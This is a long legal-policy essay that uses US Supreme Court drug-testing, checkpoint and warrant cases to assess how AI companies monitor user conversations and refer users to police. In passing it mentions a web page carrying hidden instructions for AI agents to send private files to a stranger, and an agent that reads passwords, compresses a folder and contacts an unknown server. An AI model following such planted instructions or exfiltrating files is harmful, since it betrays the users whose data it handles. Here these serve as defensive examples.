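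Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, compared the programme to airport security. In 15 years, airports had screened more than 9.5 billion passengers and found 42,000 firearms, roughly one for every 226,000 passengers. He argued that when a programme aims to deter, finding little is better seen as "a hallmark of success".

This argument is weaker than it looks, because it can justify a programme whatever the tests find. The Service could cite many positives as evidence that it needed testing, or few as evidence that testing worked. The case for airport screening could at least rely on hijackings that happened before screening began.

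Under the programme, the Service could not give a result to prosecutors or any other agency without the employee's written consent, an important protection that the railway rules lacked. A laboratory also had to confirm each positive with a second, more precise method. Under later federal rules, before the employer learned of a positive result, a doctor considered whether something innocent, such as a prescribed medicine, could explain it.

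The Court declined to rule on testing a third group, employees who handled classified material. The Service's list of jobs subject to testing included baggage clerks, messengers and an animal caretaker, and the Court suspected that the list covered more people than the purpose of the testing required.

Justice Scalia had joined the majority in *Skinner*, but he dissented here because "neither frequency of use nor connection to harm is demonstrated, or even likely". The government had cited no instance in which drug use had led a customs officer to take a bribe or shoot badly. He saw no more reason to expect officers who used drugs to take bribes from drug smugglers than to expect officers who wore diamonds to take bribes from diamond smugglers.

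Scalia thought the programme's real motive was the one the commissioner gave in a memo to staff, which was to set an important example in the struggle against drugs. He replied that "the impairment of individual liberties cannot be the means of making a point". He allowed an exception for places such as the secured area of a nuclear power plant, where the possible harm might be so catastrophic that a general worry about drugs would be enough to justify testing.

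Scalia's dissent is more useful than Kennedy's opinion for designing a monitoring programme, because Scalia wanted evidence that the harm occurs in the group being tested and that the behaviour the test detects leads to that harm. Kennedy required little more than a serious national problem and an important job.

### From school athletes to the choir

Scalia wrote the majority opinion in the next case, *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995), in which the Court upheld random drug tests of school athletes by six votes to three. This time there was evidence of a drug problem, which had been missing in *Von Raab*. Teachers in Vernonia, a small logging town in Oregon, had reported a sharp rise in drug use and disorder, and the trial court had found that athletes were leaders of the local drug culture. The district tested every athlete at the start of the season and then a random 10 per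 cent of them each week. James Acton, a seventh grader who wanted to play football, could not join the team because he and his parents refused to sign the consent form.

Scalia reasoned that pupils have less privacy than adults because a school acts as their guardian, and that athletes have less still because they change and shower together. The school did not give results to the police or use them for ordinary discipline. He also thought that testing only suspected pupils could be worse, because teachers might single out troublemakers who didn't take drugs, and being tested would become a mark of shame.

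Justice O'Connor's dissent in Vernonia is the strongest judicial case for waiting for suspicion. She argued that requiring suspicion limits how many people a bad policy can harm, because officials search one person at a time, whereas a blanket rule can reach millions. It also gives people some control, since they can usually avoid a search by not behaving suspiciously. An innocent athlete in Vernonia could avoid the test only by giving up sports.

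Finally, she argued that testing based on suspicion would have worked in Vernonia. Teachers had seen pupils who appeared to be drunk or on drugs, and the school could have tested those pupils. But she found almost no evidence of a drug problem at Acton's own school.

O'Connor's argument was stronger on these facts. The railway workers in *Skinner* showed few outward signs of impairment, but the school had justified its programme by citing signs its teachers had noticed. Scalia's worry about teachers picking on unpopular pupils is fair, but a school can address it by requiring a written reason for each test and having a second person check the reason.

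In *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002), the Court went further and upheld drug tests for all pupils in competitive activities at schools in Tecumseh, Oklahoma. Lindsay Earls, who challenged the policy, sang in the show choir and belonged to the academic team. Justice Thomas wrote for the five-justice majority that the school did not have to wait until many of its pupils were using drugs to start testing.

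Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, called the programme "capricious, even perverse" because it tested the wrong pupils. Those who join clubs are less likely than others to use drugs, and testing might drive pupils who did use drugs away from activities that could help them. Any scan that people can avoid by going elsewhere can fail in the same way, because people with something to hide can leave while the scan keeps examining those who have no reason to.

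### Candidates for office

Between the two school cases, the Court struck down a testing programme for the first time, in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997). A 1990 Georgia law required candidates for certain state offices to pass a urine drug test before they could appear on the ballot. The Court rejected it by eight votes to one, even though the test was not very intrusive. Candidates could give the sample at their own doctor's office and controlled who saw the result.

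Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the need was "symbolic, not 'special'". Georgia had no evidence that its officials used drugs, and the jobs did not involve the immediate physical danger of driving a train or carrying a gun. The test was also unlikely to catch anyone, because candidates chose the date within a 30-day period and could stop taking drugs beforehand. Unlike customs officers at work, candidates already face constant scrutiny from rivals and the press.

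This is close to Scalia's reasoning in *Von Raab*, although Ginsburg distinguished that decision rather than overruling it. She accepted that a state doesn't always need proof of an existing drug problem, but said such proof would help show that the need was real. *Chandler* also shows that a test can be unlawful even if it is mild.

### Hospital tests that led to arrests

The case closest to the monitoring of AI users is *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered drug tests at a public hospital in South Carolina. In April 1989 the hospital began testing the urine of some maternity patients for cocaine. At first it sent those who tested positive to counselling, but cocaine use among its patients did not appear to fall. About four months later, a nurse heard on the news that police in another city were arresting pregnant women who used cocaine. She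 told the hospital's lawyer, who wrote to the local prosecutor and offered to help.

The prosecutor set up a task force that included the police. Under its policy, staff tested any patient who met at least one of nine criteria, such as having had no prenatal care. None of the courts that heard the case found that these criteria gave staff reasonable suspicion of cocaine use. Warning signs can therefore trigger a test without amounting to reasonable suspicion.

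The policy set out how to preserve samples as evidence and which crime to charge at each stage of pregnancy. From the 28th week, a woman could be charged with distributing drugs to a minor, the fetus. The hospital used the threat of arrest to push patients into treatment. Staff tested Crystal Ferguson for drugs without her consent at a routine prenatal check-up in June 1991 (Gagan, 2000, *Ferguson v. City of Charleston, South Carolina*). She agreed to counselling, but when she gave birth that August, staff tested her again and found traces of cocaine. She was one of ten women who sued after their arrests.

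The Court ruled against the hospital by six votes to three, on the assumption that the women had not given informed consent. The hospital argued that it wanted to protect mothers and babies. Justice Stevens accepted that this may have been the ultimate goal, but he judged the tests by their immediate objective, which was to generate evidence for the police. If the ultimate goal were what mattered, officials could justify almost any search, since law enforcement always serves some worthy goal.

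Stevens looked at how the programme worked in practice to find its primary purpose, as the Court had done with a road checkpoint in *Edmond* four months earlier. Police and prosecutors decided who would receive positive results. They had access to the nurse's files on women who had tested positive, attended meetings about the women's progress and coordinated the arrests with staff. Yet the policy did not change any patient's prenatal care.

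The consequences of a positive result set Charleston apart from the other five programmes.

| Case | People tested | After a positive test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skinner* (1989) | Railway crews | Evidence for the accident inquiry, possible dismissal | Upheld, 7–2 |
| *Von Raab* (1989) | Customs employees | No promotion, possible dismissal | Upheld, 5–4 |
| *Vernonia* (1995) | School athletes | Treatment or suspension from sport | Upheld, 6–3 |
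| *Chandler* (1997) | Candidates for office | No place on the ballot | Struck down, 8–1 |
| *Ferguson* (2001) | Maternity patients | Arrest, which most could later avoid by completing treatment | Struck down, 6–3 |
| *Earls* (2002) | Pupils in competitive activities | Counselling, then suspension from activities | Upheld, 5–4 |

Justice Kennedy agreed with the outcome in *Ferguson* but criticised the reasoning. He pointed out that every drug test, including those he had voted to uphold, has the immediate purpose of producing evidence of drug use. In his view, the Charleston policy was unconstitutional because the police helped design it and it relied on arrests or the threat of them. His account is easier to apply than the majority's, because anyone can check who wrote a policy and who receives the results, while people can keep disagreeing about whether a purpose is immediate or ultimate.

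Scalia dissented. He thought the patients were really objecting to the hospital's reports to the police, which he didn't consider searches. He added that the hospital had begun the tests for medical reasons, before the police were involved. That was true in April 1989, but once the policy took effect, staff were collecting samples under rules the police had helped write.

### Did the Court merge two kinds of search?

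Eve Primus, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Disentangling Administrative Searches* (2011) that much of the confusion comes from treating two different kinds of search as one. In a dragnet, officials search everyone in a place or activity, as the housing inspectors in *Camara* did. In what she calls a special subpopulation search, officials search someone who belongs to a group with reduced privacy, such as the schoolgirl in *T.L.O.*

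Each kind of search originally had its own safeguard. The inspectors had to get a warrant and treat buildings alike, though they did not need to suspect a particular tenant. The assistant vice-principal could search without a warrant, but only if he had a reason to suspect the girl. Primus argues that once the Court put both kinds under one doctrine, it gradually lost the ability to set meaningful limits on either.

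The drug-testing cases support her argument. In *Skinner*, the Court required neither a warrant nor suspicion, even for a search of the body. Marshall objected in dissent that the three earlier special-needs decisions had all involved evidence against the person searched. In *Vernonia*, the Court relied on pupils' reduced privacy to justify searches without suspicion, although in *T.L.O.* it had used the same idea only to lower the level of suspicion a school needed.

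AI companies could make the same mistake. A scan of every conversation is a dragnet, so it should treat users alike and look only for what it needs to find. An employee should have a specific reason to open one user's account. A company abandons both safeguards if it says users gave up their privacy by accepting its terms and treats this as permission for staff to read any account.

### Six questions for a monitoring programme

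Private organisations have long taken cues from the drug-testing cases, even where the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind them. When the Court decided the railway and customs cases, the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Drug Tests for Rail, Customs Workers* noted that the rulings would probably encourage private employers to start tests of their own. A company that uses these cases to defend its monitoring should be able to answer the questions they raise:

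- Has the harm happened in this group, or would a single case be catastrophic?
- Would anyone notice the danger without the scan?
- How much privacy do these people expect, and have they been told about the scan?
- What can the scan reveal besides the thing it is looking for?
- Who chooses which people to examine more closely, and by what rule?
- What happens to someone whom the scan flags, and who receives the result?

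Scans for planned violence do well on the first two. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's flagged account and the cases OpenAI has referred to the police are the sort of evidence Scalia found missing in *Von Raab*, although they don't show how many attacks scanning prevents. Often no one else could notice the warning signs, because the conversation is private, like the wiring behind a wall. The need for scanning is weaker where a victim can complain, as a stalker's target sometimes can.

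The case for scanning without suspicion differs from one harm to another, so a company should justify each thing it scans for separately. A scan for help with biological weapons could fall under Scalia's exception for catastrophic harm, even if no user has ever built one. That exception doesn't cover a scan for rude or politically awkward messages, and if a company runs one mainly to look responsible, the need is symbolic, like Georgia's need to drug-test political candidates.

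AI users have a much stronger claim to privacy than railway workers. They haven't taken a dangerous job in a regulated industry, and many tell a chatbot things they would not tell a colleague. Marshall wrote in *Skinner* that employees don't give up privacy in their letters and diaries by giving their employer basic financial information. The woman arrested in Florida said she used Claude as a diary.

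The scan can also reveal far more than a drug test. Federal rules allowed the customs laboratory to test for only five drugs. Hash-matching is similarly narrow, but a language model that reads whole conversations could just as easily report a user's illness, religion or plans to join a union. The technology doesn't prevent this, so the company needs a written list of what the scanner may report.

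The customs programme was also better at catching mistakes. AI companies have people check serious flags, much as the doctor checked positive tests, but the doctor could consider the employee's explanation before the employer heard anything. AI users usually have to appeal after the ban. The company can't wait for an explanation in an emergency, but for most flags it could ask for one before acting.

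Scanning every user prevents favouritism in who is scanned, but choosing which flagged accounts to investigate or refer still allows it. Railway workers could read the rules on when they would be tested, whereas OpenAI's users can't read the criteria its staff use to decide when to call the police.

### When a safety scan ends with the police

Charleston's programme resembles the AI companies' scans in some uncomfortable ways. People came to the hospital for help, staff examined what they provided, and some of the results went to the police. The hospital also said it was protecting people.

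But the daily operation, which is what Stevens examined, is different. Most flags at an AI company never reach the police, and there is no public evidence that the police write the company's criteria or attend its reviews. *Ferguson* also expressly distinguishes the case of doctors who, while treating a patient, come across something they must report. One of its examples is an American Medical Association rule on patients who threaten serious harm to someone and may well carry it out. That rule is close to the test that OpenAI says it uses.

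But a doctor who hears a threat during treatment was not looking for one, whereas an AI company builds software to find threats. Some of the company's scans are therefore meant from the start both to stop the model from helping and to find people the police should know about. The second purpose is a problem under Stevens's test if it becomes the main one, while whether the police are involved in the programme matters more under Kennedy's.

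A company can pass both tests if it writes its own criteria, refers only serious threats to people's safety, and tells users plainly when it will do so. Its monitoring would become more like the Charleston program if the police suggested phrases to search for, if it sent them regular lists of flagged users, or if it loosened its standard for referral. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which could permit referrals that look more like ordinary crime control than rescue.

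AI users also lack a protection that made the customs programme easier to accept. A customs employee's positive test could not reach a prosecutor without the employee's consent, but the Florida prosecution rests on the messages that Anthropic's scan flagged. A legislature could let companies warn the police of a danger but bar prosecutors from charging someone solely for words that only the company had read. Investigators could still use any weapons or plans they found as evidence. Prosecutors would lose some cases in which the chat is the only evidence, but a referral would work much more like a welfare check.

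If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats and report them to the police, the scans would probably count as government searches under *Skinner*, as the compulsory railway tests did, and *Ferguson* would be a serious obstacle. Even a law that only permitted scanning could have this effect if it overrode users' contracts and gave the police a right to the results. A duty to warn only of threats that staff have already found credible is legally safer, because it doesn't order anyone to search. A legal minimum for human review would come closer to ordering a search.

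## What makes a checkpoint lawful and a random stop unlawful?

American police may stop every car at a checkpoint for a few seconds without suspecting any of the drivers. An officer who picks out one car for no reason breaks the law, even if the stop is just as short. The main difference is who chooses the car, though judges also consider how long the stop lasts, how frightening it is, whether it works and what it is for. AI companies that scan every session can defend the practice much as police defend checkpoints, by arguing that everyone gets the same treatment.

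### One officer, one car

In late 1976 a Delaware patrolman stopped a car without having seen a traffic offence or anything suspicious, and found marijuana in plain view on the floor. He said he "wasn't answering any complaints" and so decided to pull the car over. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the stop was unlawful. The patrolman had followed no guidelines from his department or the state, so he could stop drivers to check their licences whenever he chose.

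Justice White left states the alternative of questioning all oncoming traffic at a roadblock. Justice Blackmun added that stopping every tenth car should be acceptable. According to an abstract from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, the Court gave no real guidelines for running such roadblocks.

The patrolman in the Delaware stop chose a car and couldn't give a good reason for his choice. Lawyers call this stop "random", which is confusing because a true lottery would take that choice away from the officer, as would a rule such as stopping every tenth car.

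Justice Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, joked that the Court had turned "misery loves company" into constitutional law. A driver does lose the same half-minute whether or not the police also stop everyone else, but an officer who must stop everyone can't use the power to harass a neighbour. Police who delay a whole town will also get complaints from people with influence, when they might have got none by stopping only a few unpopular drivers.

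### Two looks at San Clemente

The leading checkpoint case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976), about a Border Patrol post on Interstate 5 near San Clemente, California, 66 miles north of the Mexican border. Flashing signs warned drivers a mile ahead. Traffic slowed almost to a halt, and an agent looked at each car. The agent waved most through but sent a few to a side area, where other agents questioned the occupants about their citizenship, usually for three to five minutes.

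Amado Martinez-Fuerte, a lawful resident, was driving two women who had entered the country with false papers. A jury convicted him of transporting them illegally, and he appealed, arguing that the checkpoint violated the Fourth Amendment. The government conceded that the agents had no suspicion they could put into words when they pulled him aside.

The Court upheld the stop by seven votes to two. A year earlier, in *Brignoni-Ponce*, the Supreme Court had required reasonable suspicion before a roving patrol could stop a car near the border, so Justice Powell had to explain why a checkpoint was different. He accepted that the stop was much the same. But he thought a checkpoint caused law-abiding travellers less "concern or even fright", because they could learn where it was and see that it was official. Officers also had less discretion, because senior officials chose the location and the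 agents could stop only the cars that came through it.

Powell added that traffic on a major highway was too heavy for agents to study each car for signs of smuggling. A rule that required suspicion would also do little to deter smugglers whose cars looked ordinary.

According to Border Patrol figures for eight days in June 1974, about 146,000 cars passed the first agent, who sent 820 of them (0.56 per cent) aside for the second stage. Agents found people they could deport in 171 of those cars, which was 21 per cent of the cars sent aside and 0.12 per cent of all traffic.

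The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Amado Martinez-Fuerte* (1975), which the Supreme Court reversed, relied on that last figure. The judges thought it was low enough by itself to make the checkpoint unreasonable, and they objected to the "cumulative intrusion" of stopping ten million cars a year. The Supreme Court instead noted in a footnote that "roughly 20%" of referred cars contained someone deportable, which it took as a sign that the agents were choosing which cars to refer on relevant grounds.

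Both calculations are correct. The first measures how many people a checkpoint inconveniences for each offender it finds, and the second measures how well the agents choose whom to question. An AI company that publishes only the accuracy of its human reviews would leave out everyone whose sessions the software read but did not flag. Neither calculation includes the cars that carried offenders through undetected. The government believed there were many and the appeals court believed there were few, but nobody had counted them.

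### A closer look without a reason

More troublingly, the Court in *Martinez-Fuerte* allowed agents to send the 820 cars aside without any particular reason. Powell wrote that this would be constitutional even if agents chose the cars largely by "apparent Mexican ancestry". He reasoned that the questioning was brief and routine, and that selecting a few cars spared everyone else. But agents still needed consent or probable cause to search a car, as the Court had ruled in *Ortiz* (1975), a case about the same checkpoint.

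Justice Brennan, in a dissent that Justice Marshall joined, predicted that agents with no standards to follow would target people who looked Mexican, including citizens. He also rejected the idea that questioning fewer people served the Fourth Amendment. He started from the premise that the government leaves people alone, so even a smaller intrusion needs a reason. Two days after the ruling, the Ad Hoc Committee on Chicano Rights (1976), a group based near San Diego, called the decision "outrageous, offensive" and racist.

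Brennan's best argument was practical. Heavy traffic might explain why agents couldn't form a suspicion before slowing a car down, but not why they couldn't form one as it crawled past and they could see whether it was heavily loaded or had people hiding in it. The figures support him. The agents made 820 referrals in about 124 hours of operation, roughly one every nine minutes, which left enough time to write a line about each.

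At the second stage, then, the Court let officers at San Clemente choose which cars to send aside without giving a reason. Three years later, in *Prouse*, it condemned much the same kind of choice by a Delaware patrolman.

### What judges weigh

Three months after *Prouse*, the Court set out the balancing test that judges have used for checkpoints ever since. Two police officers in El Paso saw two men walking away from each other in an alley. They stopped one of the men and asked who he was. When he refused to say, they arrested him under a Texas law that made refusing a crime. The Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the officers had no specific reason to suspect him of anything.

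The Supreme Court's *Brown v. Texas* lists three things to weigh when police stop someone without arresting them:

- how serious the public problem is
- how far the stop helps to solve it
- how severely the stop interferes with the person's liberty

The Court added that police must have either specific facts about the person or "a plan embodying explicit, neutral limitations on the conduct of individual officers". These are nearly the same two safeguards that Friedman and Stein call cause and generality. A checkpoint relies on such a plan, so written rules are very important to its legal defence.

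The Supreme Court's *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) shows how lightly judges may apply the second part of the balance. Michigan had run one checkpoint for drunk drivers, under guidelines on its location and operation. Officers stopped 126 cars for an average of 25 seconds each. They held two drivers for sobriety tests and arrested one. They also arrested a third driver, who had driven through without stopping.

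A state appeals court had ruled against the programme partly because it thought checkpoints were ineffective. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, and held that elected and accountable officials, rather than judges, should choose between reasonable ways of dealing with a serious danger. It distinguished *Prouse* because Delaware had offered no data showing that its stops improved road safety.

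That standard is easy to meet, since almost any programme can produce some data. Judges can reasonably leave the choice of police tactics to officials whom voters can remove. An AI company doesn't answer to voters, so it has a weaker claim to that deference and more reason to publish evidence that its scan works.

*Sitz* is stricter than *Martinez-Fuerte* in one respect. The Court approved only the first brief stop and said that holding a driver for further tests might require individual suspicion. This is the better model for a two-stage system, because the officer then needs a reason to pick each person for a closer look.

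### The most productive checkpoint lost

Between August and November 1998, Indianapolis set up six roadblocks to find drugs. At each one, about 30 officers stopped a predetermined number of cars under written directives, and a drug-sniffing dog walked around every car. In *Edmond*, the Supreme Court struck down the programme by six votes to three because its primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime, even though it had almost all the safeguards that the random stop in *Prouse* had lacked.

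Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, described the stops as "brief, standardized, discretionless" and thought they were plainly lawful without the dog. He saw no reason why a dog that added no time to a stop should make them unlawful. The majority worried that if the police could stop everyone to look for drugs, they could do the same for any other crime, and such stops could become a routine part of American life. It said stopping everyone could still be lawful in an emergency, such as an imminent terrorist attack or a dangerous criminal fleeing along a known route.

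In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), the Supreme Court held that some crime-related stops fall outside that rule. A driver had killed a cyclist in Lombard, Illinois, and fled. A week later, police stopped cars on the same road for 10 to 15 seconds each, asked whether the drivers had seen anything, and handed them a flyer. One of the drivers, Robert Lidster, was drunk, and the police arrested him. All nine justices agreed that *Edmond* did not automatically forbid the roadblock, because the police wanted information about someone else's crime and had no reason to suspect the drivers of anything.

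Six justices also found the roadblock reasonable on its facts. Justice Stevens and two colleagues would have sent that question back to the Illinois courts.

| Checkpoint | Cars stopped | Cars sent for a closer look | Offenders found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Clemente, 1974 | About 146,000 | 820 | 171 cars (0.12%) | Upheld, 7–2 |
| Michigan, 1986 | 126 | 2 | 2 drunk drivers (1.6%) | Upheld, 6–3 |
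| Indianapolis, 1998 | 1,161 | No figure given | 104 arrests (9%), of which 55 for drugs | Struck down, 6–3 |
| Lombard, 1997 | No figure given | None planned | None sought | Upheld, 6–3 |

The yields are not strictly comparable, because agents at San Clemente counted cars and police in Indianapolis counted arrests. Still, the Indianapolis checkpoint, the only one that the Court struck down, had by far the highest yield. Its drug arrests alone amounted to 4.7 per cent of the cars stopped, about 40 times the yield at San Clemente. A high yield doesn't make a programme lawful if its purpose is wrong. It may even show why the purpose needs a limit, because officers who look at enough people will find other offences. Almost half the arrests in Indianapolis had nothing to do with drugs.

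An AI scan could expand in the same way. A company that built a scanner to find planned violence would also come across tax evasion, illegal drug use and people working without a visa. Under *Edmond*, a scan for all of these would count as ordinary crime control, however accurate it was.

*Lidster* suggests a kind of scan that is much easier to defend. Suppose a provider learns that a web page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to send private files to a stranger. The provider could search every agent's logs for visits to that page and warn the people affected. It would be examining everyone's logs, but to find witnesses and victims. To keep to that purpose, it would have to ignore anything else it found.

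### Would a lottery be fairer than suspicion?

In these cases, courts treat individual suspicion as the normal safeguard and checkpoints as an exception. The law professors Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares argue for nearly the reverse. Harcourt (2010) summarised their proposal as remodelling Fourth Amendment protections along the lines of randomised checkpoints, and Harcourt and Meares (2011) developed it in a law review article.

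Defenders of random stops point out that suspicion is seldom as individual as the law supposes. An officer who stops a young man in a poor neighbourhood because he looks nervous is relying on traits he shares with many others, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Officers then stop the same people again and again. If they chose by lottery, or stopped everyone, they would also stop people who never attract suspicion. Benin (2013), in *Randomizing Immigration Enforcement*, describes the intended benefits as even-handed enforcement and relief for people who now face discriminatory targeting.

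If agents at the San Clemente checkpoint chose drivers partly by appearance, a citizen of Mexican descent who commuted along Interstate 5 could expect far more questioning than other commuters, for a reason he couldn't change.

The first objection, which O'Connor also raised against blanket drug tests in schools, is that spreading an intrusion more fairly means intruding on more people. A blanket search also frees officials from having to give a reason for stopping any particular person, so a judge has no such reason to review and reject. People can still challenge the programme as a whole, but judges tend to defer on that, as *Sitz* shows.

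A lottery can also be inefficient. The agents at San Clemente found someone deportable in 171 of the 820 cars they selected. If they had drawn 820 cars at random, they could have expected to find about one such car, or about ten if there were ten times as many on the road as they detected. Part of their success may have come from judging faces, which Harcourt and Meares object to, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of better clues, such as a heavily loaded car.

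Benin tested the model on immigration enforcement and concluded that, despite a promising start, it would almost certainly run into problems there. San Clemente shows one difficulty, which is that a lottery can decide which cars to stop, but someone still has to decide whom to question further, and the old biases can return at that point.

Harcourt and Meares are most persuasive where officers' hunches do little better than chance. Where there is good evidence, a better remedy for biased suspicion is to require that it rest on what a person did. Random selection is still useful for checking the system. For example, a company could have reviewers read a small random sample of the sessions its scanner passed. This would reveal what the scanner misses without anyone choosing whose sessions to read.

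### What is the stop in an AI session?

An AI company might argue that its scan doesn't stop anyone, because software reads each session without slowing it down and a person opens only the few it flags. Judge Carter argued similarly in his Ninth Circuit dissent that it was more reasonable to say the Border Patrol had stopped only the 820 cars it sent aside. But by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that the checkpoint stops were seizures.

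Carter's argument is weaker for AI. The first agent at San Clemente could only slow a car or send it aside, but an automated flag can keep a Claude user's conversation on file for up to two years, and ChatGPT can end a chat automatically, both before any person has read the conversation.

The agent at the checkpoint could also look only through the windows, and needed consent or probable cause to open the boot. A language model that reads whole conversations is in effect searching every car's boot. Hash-matching is more like the dog in Indianapolis, which could signal only drugs, because it flags only files that match known ones.

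Duration matters too. Powell counted it in the checkpoint's favour that drivers passed it at a known place and officers would not stop them elsewhere. A scan of all sessions has no such limit. It is more like having an officer ride in the car, because it covers every message for as long as the person uses the service.

Courts have not worked out how to treat this kind of surveillance. In *Digital Rummaging*, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2024) argues that judges have to apply tests about trespass and reasonable expectations of privacy that focus on the wrong questions about digital evidence. It is most sensible to treat the scan as a stop, though a mild one if the software looks for very little and the company deletes whatever the software doesn't flag. Human review is a second, more serious stop that needs its own justification.

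### Who holds the discretion?

A scan has one advantage over a roadblock: software can apply the same rule to every session without personal bias against a user, while an officer can always look harder at one driver than another. The discretion moves to whoever writes the scanner's instructions and sets the score at which it flags a session. An engineer who adds a line to those instructions can change how a company treats hundreds of millions of people the same day, whereas a Border Patrol agent with a bad idea could affect only the cars in front of him.

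The rule can be biased even if the software applies it consistently. A classifier that often mistakes a dialect or a religious phrase for a threat would repeatedly send the same groups to human review, as the agents at San Clemente may have done with drivers who looked Mexican. Reviewers can check for this by comparing how often they clear flagged sessions in different languages.

*Brown* offers a workable standard here. To apply it, the company would have someone outside the review team approve each change to its list of what the scanner may report, and it would keep the old versions of the list. Reviewers would also record their reason for opening an account, because a reviewer who opens one just because it caught his eye on a slow day is doing what the Delaware patrolman did.

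Approval has to involve some actual checking. At San Clemente, a magistrate issued a ten-day warrant for the checkpoint, and he or his colleagues had renewed it 26 times by February 1975. The Ninth Circuit said the magistrate could not be more than a "rubber stamp", because the warrant left the agents to decide which drivers to detain. A company's privacy committee could easily become a rubber stamp too if it renews a scan every quarter without looking at any results.

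### Flashing lights and small print

Monitoring of AI users is less visible than the checkpoint on Interstate 5, where drivers saw signs, cones and uniformed officers and knew afterwards that an officer had looked at their car. AI users get notice through a paragraph in a privacy policy, and they usually can't tell whether the scanner flagged a session or whether a person read it.

Powell considered whether a stop was open as well as how much it frightened people. He thought that a visible, regular checkpoint reassured drivers that the stop was official, and he noted that they could challenge an unreasonable one in court afterwards. A secret scan doesn't frighten people, because they don't notice it, but that can't count in its favor, or the police could improve any search by hiding it. Secrecy also prevents users from challenging a flag they never learn about.

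Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Sitz*, thought sobriety checkpoints were more like the random stops in *Prouse* than like permanent checkpoints, because they are temporary and rely on surprise. Drivers can learn where a permanent checkpoint is and avoid it or prepare for it. An AI scan falls between permanent and temporary checkpoints, because it is permanent but hard to see.

The San Clemente checkpoint suggests that companies worried about helping people evade a scan can still disclose a good deal about it. The checkpoint had been at or near the same place for more than 20 years, and although some smugglers presumably took other roads, agents still caught 171 cars in eight days.

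A short, plainly worded message when someone opens an account, separate from the terms of service, would warn users about monitoring as a highway sign warns drivers about a checkpoint. The company could also tell users when a reviewer has read a session and found nothing wrong, and how long it will keep the record. It would need to delay that second message if an investigation were still open. The message would inform cleared users, who have the most reason to complain about a review but are currently the least likely to know it happened.

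## How specific must a trigger be?

A trigger should state facts that a second person could check, and those facts should limit what a reviewer reads. American law similarly requires police warrants to be specific. The rule goes back to English lawsuits of the 1760s. Courts now disagree about how to apply it when officers search the records of millions of people to find one suspect. In 2025, federal agents used a search of this kind to identify a ChatGPT user.

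### Warrants that named nobody

In April 1763 a London weekly, *The North Briton*, attacked a speech by King George III. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, issued a warrant to find and arrest the weekly's authors, printers and publishers and seize their papers. The warrant named nobody, so Halifax's messengers decided whom to arrest. They arrested 49 people, including John Wilkes, the member of Parliament behind the article. Wilkes sued Robert Wood, an official who had supervised the search of his house, and a jury awarded him £1,000. In *Wilkes v. Wood*, Chief Justice Charles Pratt told the jurors that a power to search wherever a messenger's suspicions fell would threaten everyone in the kingdom.

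Halifax had been more careful a few months earlier, when he named John Entick, a writer for another opposition weekly, *The Monitor*. But that warrant let the messengers take all of Entick's books and papers, and they searched his house for about four hours. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Pratt, by then Lord Camden, held that no law gave Halifax the power to issue such a warrant.

A trigger for an AI monitor can be too vague about which users to review, or it can let the reviewer read too much. "Suspicious behaviour" has the first fault, like the warrant used against Wilkes, because it could describe almost any user. A rule that applies when someone asks how to make a particular explosive does identify a user, but it has the second fault, like Entick's warrant, if the reviewer may then read two years of that user's conversations.

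Americans had a similar complaint about writs of assistance, which let customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. The Fourth Amendment's drafters wrote its particularity rule to prevent such searches. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Kagan repeated an older statement of the rule's aim, that a search should be "carefully tailored to its justifications".

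### Hunches and tips

Police often have to act before they can get a warrant. In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, saw two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man. He thought they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns on two of them.

Nothing McFadden had seen the men do was illegal, but in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld his search by eight votes to one because he could point to "specific and articulable facts" that together suggested a robbery. A hunch would not have been enough. The facts also limited the search. Because he suspected an armed robbery, he could feel for weapons, but he couldn't go through the men's pockets for anything else.

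An AI agent's actions can become suspicious in combination in the same way. The agent may have a good reason to read a file of passwords, compress a folder or connect to a server it has never used. If it does all three within ten minutes, someone should investigate, and can cite the combination as the reason.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular Miami bus stop with a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who matched the description, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful because the police had no good reason to suspect him. Anyone who walked past could have described the boy's shirt, so the accurate description did not show that the caller knew about a gun. The justices refused to make an exception for firearms, but they left open whether a tip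 about a bomb would need less support.

A company that receives an anonymous complaint about an account has the same problem. The complainant may know the account's name because they are a rival or former partner of its owner. If they allege that an agent stole files on Tuesday, the company can first check, without reading any conversations, whether the agent sent out any files that day.

*Terry* gave the police an option between doing nothing and making an arrest. In *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), Gregory Brazeal proposes a similar approach to digital surveillance, requiring reasonable suspicion for lesser intrusions and probable cause for serious ones. He argues that if every digital search requires probable cause, courts will tend to decide that the lesser intrusions aren't searches at all, which leaves those intrusions with no constitutional limits.

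Justice Douglas, who dissented in *Terry*, objected that the police could now search people on weaker grounds than a judge would need to issue a warrant. New York's experience supports his worry. The police there made about 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012, and roughly 88 per cent ended without an arrest or a summons. Officers could justify a stop by ticking a box marked "furtive movements" on a form. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that the city had violated the Fourth Amendment. A lower standard is reasonable for a small intrusion, but the officer or reviewer has to write down what happened rather than just tick a box marked "furtive movements" or "anomalous session".

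### How courts came to trust drug dogs

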